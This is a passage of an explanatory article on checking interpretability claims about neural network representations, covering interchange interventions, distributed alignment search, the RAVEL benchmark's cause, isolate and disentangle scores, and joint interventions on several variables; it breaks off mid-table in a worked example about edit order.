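# Isolation tests and joint interventions for checking interventions on neural network representations

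## How interventions test what a network represents

Isolation tests and joint interventions are two checks on claims about what part of a neural network represents. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained networks carry out. Researchers often claim that a group of numbers inside a network represents something people can name, such as the continent a city lies in. They usually test such a claim by replacing those numbers with their values from a different input and seeing whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Since 2023, researchers have often used optimization to find which numbers to replace. The more freedom the optimization has, the weaker the evidence from a successful replacement, and the two checks are meant to partly compensate for this.

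### Activations and causal models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, each layer produces one list for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in the text. In Meta's Llama2-7B, each list has 4,096 entries. The entries have no labels. A concept is usually spread over many entries, each of which usually helps represent several concepts.

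Researchers can look for a concept in a network by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the activations. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To state a causal claim about how the network uses it, researchers first need a hypothesis about the whole computation. They write this hypothesis as a high-level causal model, a small algorithm with named variables in which a fixed rule computes each variable from earlier ones. To intervene on the causal model, they override one rule by setting its variable to a chosen value, then recompute everything downstream to get the new output.

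A small task called hierarchical equality illustrates such a model. The input is four objects, and the correct output is the value of (x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4), which is true when both pairs match or when neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) give true, and (A, B, C, C) gives false. The natural causal model has two intermediate variables, one for whether the left pair matches and one for whether the right pair does, and compares them to produce the output.

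Other algorithms also solve the task. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers one that computes only the left equality and does the rest in a single step, and another that stores x1 and does all the computation at the end. All of these algorithms give the right answer on every input, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. Their outputs differ only when someone changes an intermediate value.

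If a network implements a causal model, changing a variable in the model and changing the corresponding activations in the network must lead to the same result. Lorenz and Tull (2026) state this requirement more generally in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. Intervening on the detailed system and then translating its state into the simple model's terms must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the simple model. This relation is called causal abstraction.

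### The interchange intervention

An experimenter who changes a network's activations has to choose new values for them. Most possible values never occur on any input, and the network's behavior with such values is weak evidence of how it normally works. In *RAVEL*, a benchmark built around facts about cities and other entities, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason for taking the new values from a second, real input.

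The leading example uses two cities. The network processes the base input, "Paris is in the continent of", and the source input, "Tokyo is a large city", supplies the replacement activations. Cities have several attributes, such as continent, country and language. Suppose the hypothesis is that the activations at the city's name hold the continent separately from the other attributes.

The network may not represent the continent in a separate subset of the 4,096 entries, so before an interchange intervention the experimenter re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. The alignment map (which Huang and colleagues call a featurizer) is the function that does this. It must be invertible, so that each list of new coordinates corresponds to exactly one list of activations. A variable's block is the group of new coordinates that the hypothesis assigns to it.

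1. Run the network on the source input, apply the alignment map to the activations at "Tokyo", and record the values in the continent block.
2. Run the network on the base input as far as the same layer, and apply the same map to the activations at "Paris".
3. Overwrite the continent block with Tokyo's values. Leave every other coordinate alone.
4. Apply the inverse of the map to turn the edited coordinates back into ordinary activations.
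5. Let the remaining layers run and read the output.

If the block holds the continent, the network should now answer "Asia" where it would have answered "Europe".

The same procedure applies to hierarchical equality. With (A, A, B, B) as the base and (C, D, E, E) as the source, the left equality is true on the base and false on the source. Swapping the source's value into the causal model gives false == true, so the answer changes from true to false. If a network implements this causal model, its answer must change in the same way when the experimenter swaps in the source's values for the block that represents the left equality.

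One pair of inputs proves little, so researchers repeat the procedure over many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (interventions after which the network's output matches the causal model's) / (all interventions tried)

A network from Geiger and colleagues, small enough to check by hand, shows how much the coordinates matter. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output true only if both are 1. Its two hidden activations are

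h1 = x1·cos 20° − x2·sin 20°

h2 = x1·sin 20° + x2·cos 20°

and it outputs true when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. The causal model copies the first input into a variable V1 and the second into V2, then outputs "V1 and V2". An obvious guess is that h1 holds V1. To test it, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The causal model now has V1 = 1 and V2 = 1, so it predicts true. In the network, h1 from the source is 0.60 and h2 from the base is 0.94. They add up to 1.54, and the output stays false.

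The guess failed because it used the wrong coordinates. Rotating (h1, h2) by −20° undoes the rotation built into the network's weights and recovers x1 and x2 exactly. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88 and the output is true, as predicted.

The intervention succeeds for all 16 pairs of base and source in the rotated coordinates and for 15 of them in the original ones. The original coordinates thus reach an IIA of 94% even though h1 mixes both inputs and so does not hold V1 by itself, which shows that the wrong block can still get a high score.

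### Learning the alignment map

In a network this small one can see the right rotation from the weights. For larger networks Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the alignment map by gradient descent, the procedure of adjusting parameters in small steps that each lower an error. The map in DAS is an orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix can rotate or reflect the space of activations but cannot stretch or bend it, and its inverse is simply its transpose. The whole edit then reduces to

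h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P is the projection onto the directions that make up the block. Only the part of the difference between the two inputs that lies along those directions enters the base run.

The researcher chooses the layer and the size of each block in advance. At every training step, the program draws a base and one or more sources, computes what the causal model outputs after the swap, and performs the swap in the network. It then adjusts the matrix to raise the probability that the network gives to the causal model's answer. The network and the causal model stay frozen. Training uses only the final answer and does not specify what the block should contain.

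DAS did much better than earlier methods on hierarchical equality. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, then searched its first layer of 16 neurons for the two equality variables. With eight coordinates per variable, IIA reached 100%. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. The rival causal model that only stores x1 got 52% with blocks of the same size, about chance for a true-or-false task. In the third layer, even the two-equality model fell to 50%. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, but the gap is wide enough that IIA separates the hypotheses here.

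*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to learn the sizes of the blocks as well, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to say whether a price falls between two bounds, which Alpaca does correctly 85% of the time. A causal model with two true-or-false variables, one for each bound, reached an IIA at or above that accuracy. Two other causal models, one using the midpoint of the bounds and one treating them as a single interval, peaked at around 72%. An IIA means little without a baseline such as a random rotation, which already scores about 60% for those two models and about 50% for the two-variable one.

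Using an orthogonal matrix assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions in activation space. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, may be false for some variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, store some sequences non-linearly. An orthogonal matrix could entirely miss a variable stored this way. Geiger and colleagues had already noted that the definition doesn't require a matrix. Any invertible function will work if gradient descent can train it, and they named invertible neural networks as a candidate.

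It may seem odd that a neural network can be invertible, since ordinary ones throw information away. The reversible residual network, which Sutter and colleagues used, manages it by splitting the activations into two halves, a and b, and computing

a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

Here F and G can be any neural networks. To invert the map, one first subtracts G(a′) from b′ to recover b, then subtracts F(b) from a′ to recover a. Stacking more of these layers, or widening F and G, makes the map as flexible as one likes and keeps it invertible.

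Replacing the matrix with such an expressive map leaves the five steps of the intervention, the training error and the score unchanged, but the map itself can do more computation. An orthogonal matrix only rotates the space, whereas a stack of neural networks can work out answers. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some unrestricted map gives a perfect IIA. Muratore and Mathis keep their maps linear partly because a success with a non-linear map is weaker evidence. This precaution is reasonable, but it does not help a researcher who suspects that the variable is stored non-linearly, and the 94% in the small example came from a map with no flexibility at all.

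### What the final output leaves out

Both problems come from how IIA works. Muratore and Mathis observe that the score uses only the causal model's output under the intervention, not its variables, its rules or the links between them. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) introduce *PLOT*, a faster method for locating variables that they still benchmark on hierarchical equality. They similarly caution that a high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an abstraction.

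In the Paris and Tokyo example, the edit to the continent block produced "Asia", so the intervention counts as a success. But the answer would also be "Asia" if the block held everything the network has stored about the city, because overwriting it would turn Paris into Tokyo in every respect. To tell the two cases apart, we can make the same edit and ask about something else. If the block holds only the continent, the prompt "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French", and a question about the country should still lead to "France". The isolate score measures how often such answers stay the same. Plain DAS does nothing to encourage the network to preserve them, because, as Huang and colleagues note, its training error covers only the attribute that is supposed to change.

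Hierarchical equality is less prone to this failure because its one output depends on both variables. With (A, A, B, B) as the base and (C, D, E, F) as the source, the causal model predicts false when the source's left equality replaces the base's. If the block carried over everything from the source, the network would output the source's answer, true, and IIA would count that as an error.

A network can give the right answer after each of two interventions alone and still give the wrong answer when both are made at once, if the two edits interfere with each other. In (A, A, B, B), for example, both equalities are true. Swapping in a false left equality should make the answer false, and so should swapping in a false right equality from another source. Making both swaps should make the answer true again, because false == false.

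Whether IIA detects this depends on which swaps a study includes. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows several sources at once, and their training data for the two-equality model mix single and double swaps. Wu and colleagues used one source at a time, and Chang and colleagues score each variable separately and average the results. An average over single swaps includes no joint interventions, so it cannot show whether two edits still work when made together.

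## Cause and isolate scores

Measuring isolation requires questions about the variables that an intervention should not change, and a network that can answer them. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) to provide many such questions.

### How RAVEL builds its test

RAVEL covers five types of entity. Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type, so a researcher can pick any attribute as the target and test whether the others stay fixed.

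| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, time zone, latitude, longitude | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | biological category, color, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
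| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

Huang and colleagues chose these attributes partly because some are much more closely related than others. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. The time zone makes the country easy to guess but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude have little to do with each other, but both are numbers, so questions about them have the same possible answers.

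The prompts come in two kinds. In an attribute prompt, such as "Paris is in the continent of", the model must supply one attribute of a named entity. Some attribute prompts use JSON, a data format with labeled fields, because training data may often link entities and attributes in that form. Others begin with a few solved examples. An entity prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", mentions an entity without requiring the model to supply an attribute. Huang and colleagues took the entity prompts from Wikipedia.

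The base input is always an attribute prompt because the network has to produce an answer that can be scored. The source can be either kind of prompt, and if it is an attribute prompt, it can be for any attribute. A continent block therefore has to hold Tokyo's continent even when the source is a prompt for the language spoken there, or for no attribute at all.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret if the network answers incorrectly even without it. Huang and colleagues therefore kept only the entities and templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate. That left 800 cities with 90 templates, and 2,800 entities across all five types. The model answers between 94% and 97% of the remaining prompts correctly, depending on the type. A latitude or longitude counts as correct if it is within 2 degrees of the true value.

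The benchmark has two settings, which differ in what is new at test time. The Entity setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for choosing hyperparameters and a quarter for the final test, while the templates stay the same. The Context setting splits the templates in the same way and keeps the entities the same.

The Entity setting is usually much harder for a method that learns to recognize values. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama2-7B's activations. In the Context setting, the probes predicted almost every attribute with 100% accuracy. In the Entity setting, where the test entities are unseen, accuracy was 96% for a city's continent but 18% for latitude and 0% for a verb's past tense. Each verb has its own past tense, so a classifier's training data never includes the right answers for the test verbs. An interchange intervention can still succeed on them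 because it copies activations, and the network's later layers then produce the word.

### The three scores

Suppose the target is attribute A. The cause score uses only base prompts that ask about A:

cause(A) = (interventions on A's block after which the answer is the source's value of A) / (interventions on A's block where the base prompt asks about A)

The isolate score comes from interventions on the same block with base prompts about the other attributes. It is a plain average with one term for each of them:

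isolate(A) = (1/m) · Σ over the m other attributes B of (share of answers about B that keep the base's value)

The disentangle score weights the two equally:

disentangle(A) = (cause(A) + isolate(A)) / 2

Here is a small invented example with two cities and three attributes. In every row, the intervention replaces the continent block.

| Base prompt | Source city | Right answer | Network's answer | Correct? |
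|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Tokyo | Asia | Asia | yes |
| Tokyo is in the continent of | Paris | Europe | Europe | yes |
| Paris belongs to the continent of | Tokyo | Asia | Europe | no |
| Tokyo belongs to the continent of | Paris | Europe | Europe | yes |
| Paris is in the country of | Tokyo | France | Japan | no |
| Tokyo is in the country of | Paris | Japan | France | no |
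| People in Paris speak | Tokyo | French | French | yes |
| People in Tokyo speak | Paris | Japanese | Japanese | yes |

Three of the four continent questions get the source's value, so the cause score is 0.75. Both language questions keep the base's value but neither country question does, so the isolate score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The disentangle score is (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625, or 62.5 on the percentage scale that researchers mostly use.

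The separate scores are more informative than the combined score of 62.5. They show that intervening on this block changes the continent most of the time, but also changes the country. The isolate score is averaged within each attribute and then across attributes, so ten more correct answers about language would leave it at 0.5.

RAVEL averages the disentangle score over the attributes of each entity type, then averages those means over the five types to get its headline number.

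### What a null intervention scores

A null intervention changes no activations, so the network still gives the base's answers. If the network answers all the base prompts correctly, the isolate score is 100. If every source differs from its base in the target attribute, the cause score is 0. When both conditions hold, the disentangle score is 50. Huang and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their formulas.

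If the two entities differed in every attribute, perfectly replacing everything at once would also score 50, with a cause score of 100 and an isolate score of 0. Huang and colleagues tried a version of this in Llama2-7B by replacing all 4,096 activations at the last token of the entity's name. It scored 40.5 in the Entity setting and 39.5 in the Context setting, both lower than the score for doing nothing.

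The shortfall must come from answers that match neither entity. A full replacement makes the same edit whichever attribute is the target, so the average cause score is the share of answers that match the source, and the average isolate score is the share that match the base. In the Entity setting these shares add up to 81%, so at least 19% of the answers matched neither entity. One likely reason is that the edit covers only one token at one layer. Later tokens can already have picked up information about Paris from earlier layers, and the network then continues from a mixture of information about the two cities.

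The reference value of 50 assumes that the network answers the base prompts correctly and that the source has a different value from the base. Llama2-7B answers correctly 94% to 97% of the time after filtering, so its null score is between 47 and 49. Paris and Berlin are on the same continent, so with that pair the answer "Europe" would count as a success for the cause score even if the intervention had changed nothing.

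Huang and colleagues state no rule that removes pairs sharing a value, but the cause test seems to mostly avoid them, judging by the detailed scores in their appendix. The size of a physical object has only four possible values, so at least a quarter of randomly drawn pairs would share one. A method that selects individual neurons kept 98.0% of the answers about other attributes and got a cause score of only 2.0 on size. An intervention that changes so little would have scored around 25 if a quarter of the pairs had shared a size.

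Other versions of the test seem to include shared values. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for several kinds of interpretability method, uses RAVEL's cities with three attributes. On this data, Muratore and Mathis tried a random block of the same size as the one DAS uses. At its best layer, the random block scored 62 for continent and 51 for country in both models they tested.

Editing a small random block is close to making no edit. In a multiple-choice task from the same study, both scored 33.3%. If the random block also changes nothing on the city data, a score of 62 means that about 24% of the continent questions paired cities on the same continent. For country, the figure is about 2%. These rates are to be expected with 6 continents and 158 countries. The baseline for continent would then be 62 instead of 50.

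Muratore and Mathis also report an extreme case from a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One of the two variables is the identity of the repeated name. Changing it never changes the right answer, so the null intervention, which does nothing, has an IIA of 100%. A high score for this variable therefore gives no information about the block, which one would only know by measuring the null intervention.

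### Why block size matters

The DAS edit is h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base), where P projects onto the chosen block of coordinates. If the block is empty, P is zero and the edit is a null intervention. If the block contains every coordinate, P is the identity and the edit replaces h_base entirely with h_source. Any other block gives a partial replacement.

Adding a direction to a block copies more of the source into the base run. If that direction carries some information about the continent, the answer about the continent becomes more likely to change, and the cause score rises. But most directions carry a little information about several attributes, so the addition also copies some information about Tokyo's country and language. Once enough of this is copied, the answers about country and language change too, and the isolate score falls.

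A random block of k directions out of n copies, on average, k/n of the squared length of the difference between the two inputs. With 32 directions out of 4,096, this is 0.8%, which is why small random blocks have so little effect. A trained block of the same size can do far better because training selects for directions that later layers respond to.

Huang and colleagues ran each method with three block sizes, from about 1% of the coordinates to about 50%. Larger blocks generally had higher cause scores and lower isolate scores. Principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions along which activations vary most, scored best with the largest blocks for most attributes. On verbs in the Entity setting, it reached a cause score of 78.6 but an isolate score of 4.0, so it had replaced nearly everything about the verb.

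Researchers usually choose the block size by comparing disentangle scores. For DAS, Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions and kept the best size for each attribute, using data separate from the final test set. Two blocks with the same disentangle score can therefore have very different cause and isolate scores.

### Adding isolation to the training

To bring isolation into the training of DAS, Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS, or MDAS. The map is still an orthogonal matrix and the edit is the same, but the training error has a second part:

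L(A) = L_cause(A) + (1/m) · Σ over the m other attributes B of L_iso(B)

Each L is a cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer after the intervention. The right answer is the source's value of A for L_cause and the base's value of B for L_iso.

In the Paris and Tokyo example, with continent as the target, the error for one set of prompts is

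L = −log p("Asia") − ½ · log p("France") − ½ · log p("French")

Gradient descent now has to find directions that change the continent without changing the country or the language. A direction that helps produce "Asia" but also changes "France" to "Japan" lowers one term of the loss and raises another.

The table gives the disentangle scores for Llama2-7B. One of the methods, the sparse autoencoder, is a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Another, differential binary masking (DBM), leaves the activations in their original coordinates and trains a mask that selects individual neurons. MDBM is DBM with isolation added to its training error.

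| Method | How it finds the block | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null intervention | empty block (calculated, under ideal conditions) | 50 | 50 |
| Full replacement | every coordinate | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | main directions of variation, selected with a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | learned features, selected with a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | directions that a probe needs to read the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
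| DBM | trained mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | trained mask, with isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | trained directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | trained directions, with isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS has the best score in both settings, but its 60.1 out of 100 is only a modest gain over the null score of about 50. PCA and the sparse autoencoder did worse than an empty block would have.

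For cities in the Entity setting, DAS had a cause score of 73.0 and an isolate score of 51.3. The extra training in MDAS lowered the cause score to 57.1 and raised the isolate score to 89.8. With DAS, intervening on the continent block also changed the time zone 62% of the time, partly because most time zones in the data have names like "Europe/Moscow" that begin with the continent. MDAS removed most of this spillover, but some pairs, such as country and language, stayed hard to separate.

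The choice of layer also affects isolation. When Huang and colleagues ran MDAS on the country attribute at different layers, the cause score was fairly high from layer 8 onward, but the isolate score was only about 0.5 at layer 8 and rose to 0.8 by layer 16.

The improvement over DAS was uneven. In the Entity setting, the disentangle score rose by 11.3 points for cities, 5.3 for Nobel laureates and 4.2 for occupations. It fell slightly for physical objects and by 2.3 points for verbs. In the Context setting, the largest gain was for Nobel laureates, from 46.5 to 69.2.

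Researchers can weight cause and isolation unequally in training. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses MDAS to find Llama-3.1-8B's representation of a city's language. It adds the two errors together but samples questions about language and questions about the other five attributes at a ratio of 5 to 1. Sampling the target more often pushes training toward a higher cause score, so this ratio, like block size, moves the result along the trade-off between cause and isolation.

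### Other ways to combine the scores

On verbs in the Entity setting, MDAS had an isolate score of 90.2 and a cause score of 8.8. The average is 49.5, about what a null intervention would get. The blocks MDAS found disturb other attributes very little, but they also have very little effect on the target attribute. DAS looks more balanced on the same verbs, with 52.3 for cause and 51.3 for isolation, but those scores are averages over four attributes, none of which was close to balanced individually. For the past tense, DAS had a cause score of 92.0 and an isolate score of 11.9, which is nearly a full replacement. For the definition, it had a cause score of 12.0 and an isolate score of 90.3, which is nearly a null intervention.

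The disentangle score doesn't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the sum of the two scores. Two alternatives, the minimum and the harmonic mean, are high only when both scores are high. The harmonic mean is 2ci/(c + i), where c is the cause score and i is the isolate score. It stays close to the average when the two scores are similar and falls toward zero when either one does. The table shows all three measures, calculated from Huang and colleagues' scores in the Entity setting.

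| Case | Cause | Isolate | Average | Minimum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null intervention (calculated) | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, language of a city | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48.4 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| DAS, definition of a verb | 12.0 | 90.3 | 51.2 | 12.0 | 21.2 |
| DAS, past tense of a verb | 92.0 | 11.9 | 52.0 | 11.9 | 21.1 |
| DAS, country of a city | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57.0 | 30.1 | 44.3 |
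| MDAS, country of a city | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.2 | 65.6 | 73.2 |

The averages in the first four rows are within four points of each other, and the average for DAS on a city's country is only five points above the best of them. The harmonic mean clearly separates DAS on a city's country from the near-failures. It also shows a larger gain from MDAS, 29 points instead of 17.

These alternatives help only if one applies them to each attribute before averaging. The harmonic mean of DAS's overall verb scores, 52.3 and 51.3, is 51.8, the same as their average. Calculating the harmonic mean for each of the four attributes and then averaging the results gives 24.4.

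Neither alternative fixes the problem of shared values. If 24% of the pairs share a continent, a null intervention has a cause score of 24 and a harmonic mean of 39. The most informative report gives the cause and isolate scores separately for each attribute, alongside a null intervention's scores on the same pairs.

### SAEBench's version

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapts RAVEL to compare sparse autoencoders. It replaces the new coordinates with the autoencoder's features and tests whether some group of them can serve as the block for an attribute.

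Karvonen and colleagues keep the autoencoder fixed and train only a binary mask that selects which features to copy from the source, using a training error that covers both cause and isolation. Huang and colleagues had picked features with a linear classifier, which measures whether a feature carries information about the attribute but not the effect of changing that feature. Training the mask on interventions tests the autoencoder more fairly, because a poor score is less likely to come from a poor choice of features.

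The test is smaller than the original. It covers three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender), and keeps the 500 entities and 90 templates that the model handles best. The mask is trained on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation, and scored on 3,000 others. The test leaves out attributes such as birth year, on which no method in the original study had a cause score above 2.3 in the Entity setting.

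A sparse autoencoder is not a true alignment map, because it reconstructs the activations imperfectly and so has no exact inverse. Even with an empty mask, the network would continue from slightly altered activations, which alone could change some answers. In other tests, Karvonen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after the edit, but they leave it out here because including it often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02.

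Karvonen and colleagues trained a rotation and a mask together, without an autoencoder, as an upper reference point, and reached a disentangle score of 0.87. Among the autoencoders, those with more than 400 features active at once tended to do better, although researchers usually prefer between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder with few active features has to combine several concepts in each one, which would make it harder to change one attribute alone.

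SAEBench also notes that changing a few important features can change an answer even when the concept is spread over many more. A high cause score therefore does not show that the block contains everything the network stores about the attribute. Other parts of SAEBench test for this by setting features to zero and checking whether the concept disappears.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how stable these scores are by running the test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation was 0.019 for the cause score and 0.018 for the isolate score, but 0.001 for their average. If the two scores had varied independently, their average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.013. So when a run scored higher on cause, it scored lower on isolation by almost the same amount.

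A practical argument for averaging the cause and isolate scores is that smaller differences between runs become reliable. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs is reliable from 0.004 upward for the average, called the disentangle score, but only from 0.075 upward for the cause score. However, the random seed alone can move a block along the trade-off between cause and isolate while barely changing the average. Stability also doesn't prove that a score measures the right thing. Chanin could check some other SAEBench scores against artificial data with known features, but not the disentangle score, because it requires a real language model.

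Developers of new autoencoders nonetheless tend to report the average, the disentangle score. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term meant to stop sparse autoencoders from splitting one concept across several features. Its disentangle score was about the same as the unmodified version's, but the balance between cause and isolation could still have changed.

### Linear methods in 2026

The best recent comparison of linear methods uses the MIB version of RAVEL. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for this version, which includes 100,000 training examples and 1,000 public test examples. It also reports a competition on MIB in which non-linear maps brought further gains.

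MIB measures cause and isolation together in a single IIA. Its causal model's prediction depends on the question, so after a swap of the continent it predicts "Asia" for a question about the continent and "French" for a question about the language. Half of the test pairs ask about the target attribute and half about another one. The resulting IIA is very close to a disentangle score, and a reader has to compare it with the same null intervention.

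In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis compared the published MIB results with their own new linear method, which learns from the model's answers instead of from labels. These are the scores at the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random block | 62 | 51 | 55 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 |
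| Muratore and Mathis's method | 80 | 60 | 64 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 |

DAS still scores higher, as it does in Llama-3.1-8B. Muratore and Mathis think their method scores lower because the model's own answers are unreliable on this task. They found that the correct continent was the most probable of the possible answers for only 43.8% of the prompts. Sparse autoencoder features did about as well as plain neurons for continent and language, and clearly worse for country.

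At the best layer, DAS closes 61% of the gap between the random block's score and a perfect score for continent, but only 33% for country and for language. Averaged over all layers, DAS leads the random block by 14 points for continent and by 7 points for each of the other two.

It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap is due to the network and how much to the training. The best DAS scores in the table average 74, while Karvonen and colleagues reached 87 on a similar test with a trained rotation and mask. They used different entities, added attributes of Nobel laureates, and trained for ten passes over the data, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the difference is large enough that a score of 67 for country is weak evidence that no linear map could do better.

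## Joint interventions on several variables

The RAVEL, SAEBench and MIB scores come from interventions that replace one block with values from one source. A causal model also predicts what happens when several of its variables change together, and a joint intervention tests that prediction.

### How a joint intervention works

Suppose an alignment map assigns a block to each of k variables. The experimenter picks a set of these variables, a base input, and a separate source input for each variable in the set.

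The experimenter runs the causal model on each source input and records the value of the variable assigned to that source. They then run the model on the base input with all the chosen variables set to their recorded values at once. Every other variable follows its usual rule, so anything downstream of the changes is recomputed.

A joint intervention on the network follows the same steps as a single interchange intervention, except that the experimenter records one block from each source and overwrites all the chosen blocks at once before applying the inverse map. It succeeds if the network's output matches the causal model's.

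When the map is an orthogonal matrix, the edit for two variables is

h_new = h_base + P1(h_source1 − h_base) + P2(h_source2 − h_base)

where P1 and P2 project onto the two blocks.

One joint intervention in hierarchical equality uses (A, A, B, B) as the base, (C, D, E, E) as the source for the left equality and (F, F, G, H) as the source for the right one. Swapping in both false equalities should leave the answer true, because the two still match. Each source alone would give the answer false, so a network that carried over everything from either source would get this case wrong.

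For example, while the network processes a prompt about Paris, an experimenter could replace its representation of the continent with the one from Tokyo and its representation of the language with the one from Cairo. The network should then answer "Asia" for the continent, "Arabic" for the language, and still "France" for the country. This joint intervention also tests isolation, because other attributes have to stay fixed while these two change.

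IIA has the same meaning for joint interventions as for single ones. Geiger and colleagues define it, for any number of sources, as the share of all combinations of base and sources on which the network and the causal model agree. With N possible inputs, there are N² combinations for one variable and N³ for two.

### Agreement on every set of variables

Lorenz and Tull use agreement under such interventions to define a formal relation between a network and a causal model, which they call interchange abstraction. It holds if the network and the model agree for every choice of disjoint groups of non-input variables, where all variables in a group take their values from that group's own source.

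It is enough to give every variable its own source and go through the possible sets of variables, since this includes cases where two variables happen to receive the same source. There are 2^k possible sets of k variables. The empty set is the null intervention, which only requires the network to answer correctly without any edit. That leaves 2^k − 1 sets to test: 3 for two variables, 7 for three, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

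Only k of these sets contain a single variable, and the larger sets have many more combinations of sources. With two variables and 100 inputs, there are 20,000 single interventions and a million joint ones. A study that uses only single interventions therefore draws its tests from 2% of the cases the definition covers. A random sample is enough to estimate the overall score well, but it has to include joint interventions.

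Lorenz and Tull's definition, interchange abstraction, is stricter than a perfect IIA in another way, because it compares the variables' values after the intervention, whereas IIA compares only the final answers. It is weaker than constructive abstraction, the standard notion in the theory, which requires agreement for any values written into the blocks. Interchange abstraction covers only values that the network produces on some real input, because in practice those may be the only ones an experimenter can check. But the values in different blocks may come from different inputs, so a joint intervention can still create a combination that no single input would produce.

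Both definitions assign each variable a separate group of activations. For methods like DAS, which first re-express the activations, Lorenz and Tull add a version that first applies an invertible map, with the interchange abstraction holding in the new coordinates. They note that earlier work had used such interventions without defining the corresponding abstraction.

### When the order of the edits matters

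In a causal model, interventions on different variables have the same effect in any order. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves a slightly more general result for causal models without loops. Any sequence of interventions is equivalent to a single one that covers all the variables involved and keeps the last value given to each. Edits to a network must also have the same effect in any order, because otherwise "the network after both edits" could mean two different things.

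Two edits give the same result in either order if they overwrite disjoint blocks of coordinates under the same invertible map. The first edit applies the map, overwrites some coordinates and applies the inverse. The second edit starts by applying the map again, which undoes the inverse and recovers the edited coordinates, so it overwrites a separate part of the same list. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proves this for any invertible map, linear or not. One of its examples is an intervention that sets a single digit of a number. Changing the tens digit of 472 to 3 and the last digit to 9 gives 439 in either order.

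The guarantee depends on the map, because a block edit keeps part of what the base run computed rather than simply overwriting the activations. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, use the term parametric for interventions that depend on the original rule in this way. Such interventions don't generally behave like overwriting. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of an intervention that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Applying it twice restores the original value, whereas writing the same value twice has the same effect as writing it once.

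The guarantee follows from invertibility alone, so a random rotation has it too. A joint test needs order independence to be meaningful, but order independence does not show whether the blocks hold the right variables.

The guarantee does not hold when researchers learn a separate rotation for each variable. The training error of MDAS, for instance, has one target attribute, so training once for country and once for language would give two blocks that need not be at right angles.

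A two-dimensional example is enough to show the problem. Suppose the base activations are (0, 0). One training run produced direction A, (1, 0), and another produced direction B, (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees from A. The source activations are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. An edit along a direction sets the component of the activations in that direction to match the source's, so the target components are 1 along A and 0.87 along B.

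If the experimenter edits A first, the activations move to (1, 0). Their component along B is now 0.5, so the second edit adds 0.37 in direction B, and the result is (1.18, 0.32). If the experimenter edits B first, the activations move to (0.43, 0.75). The edit along A then sets the first number to 1, which gives (1, 0.75).

| Procedure | Result | Component along A (target 1) | Component along B (target 0.87) |
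|---|---|---|---|
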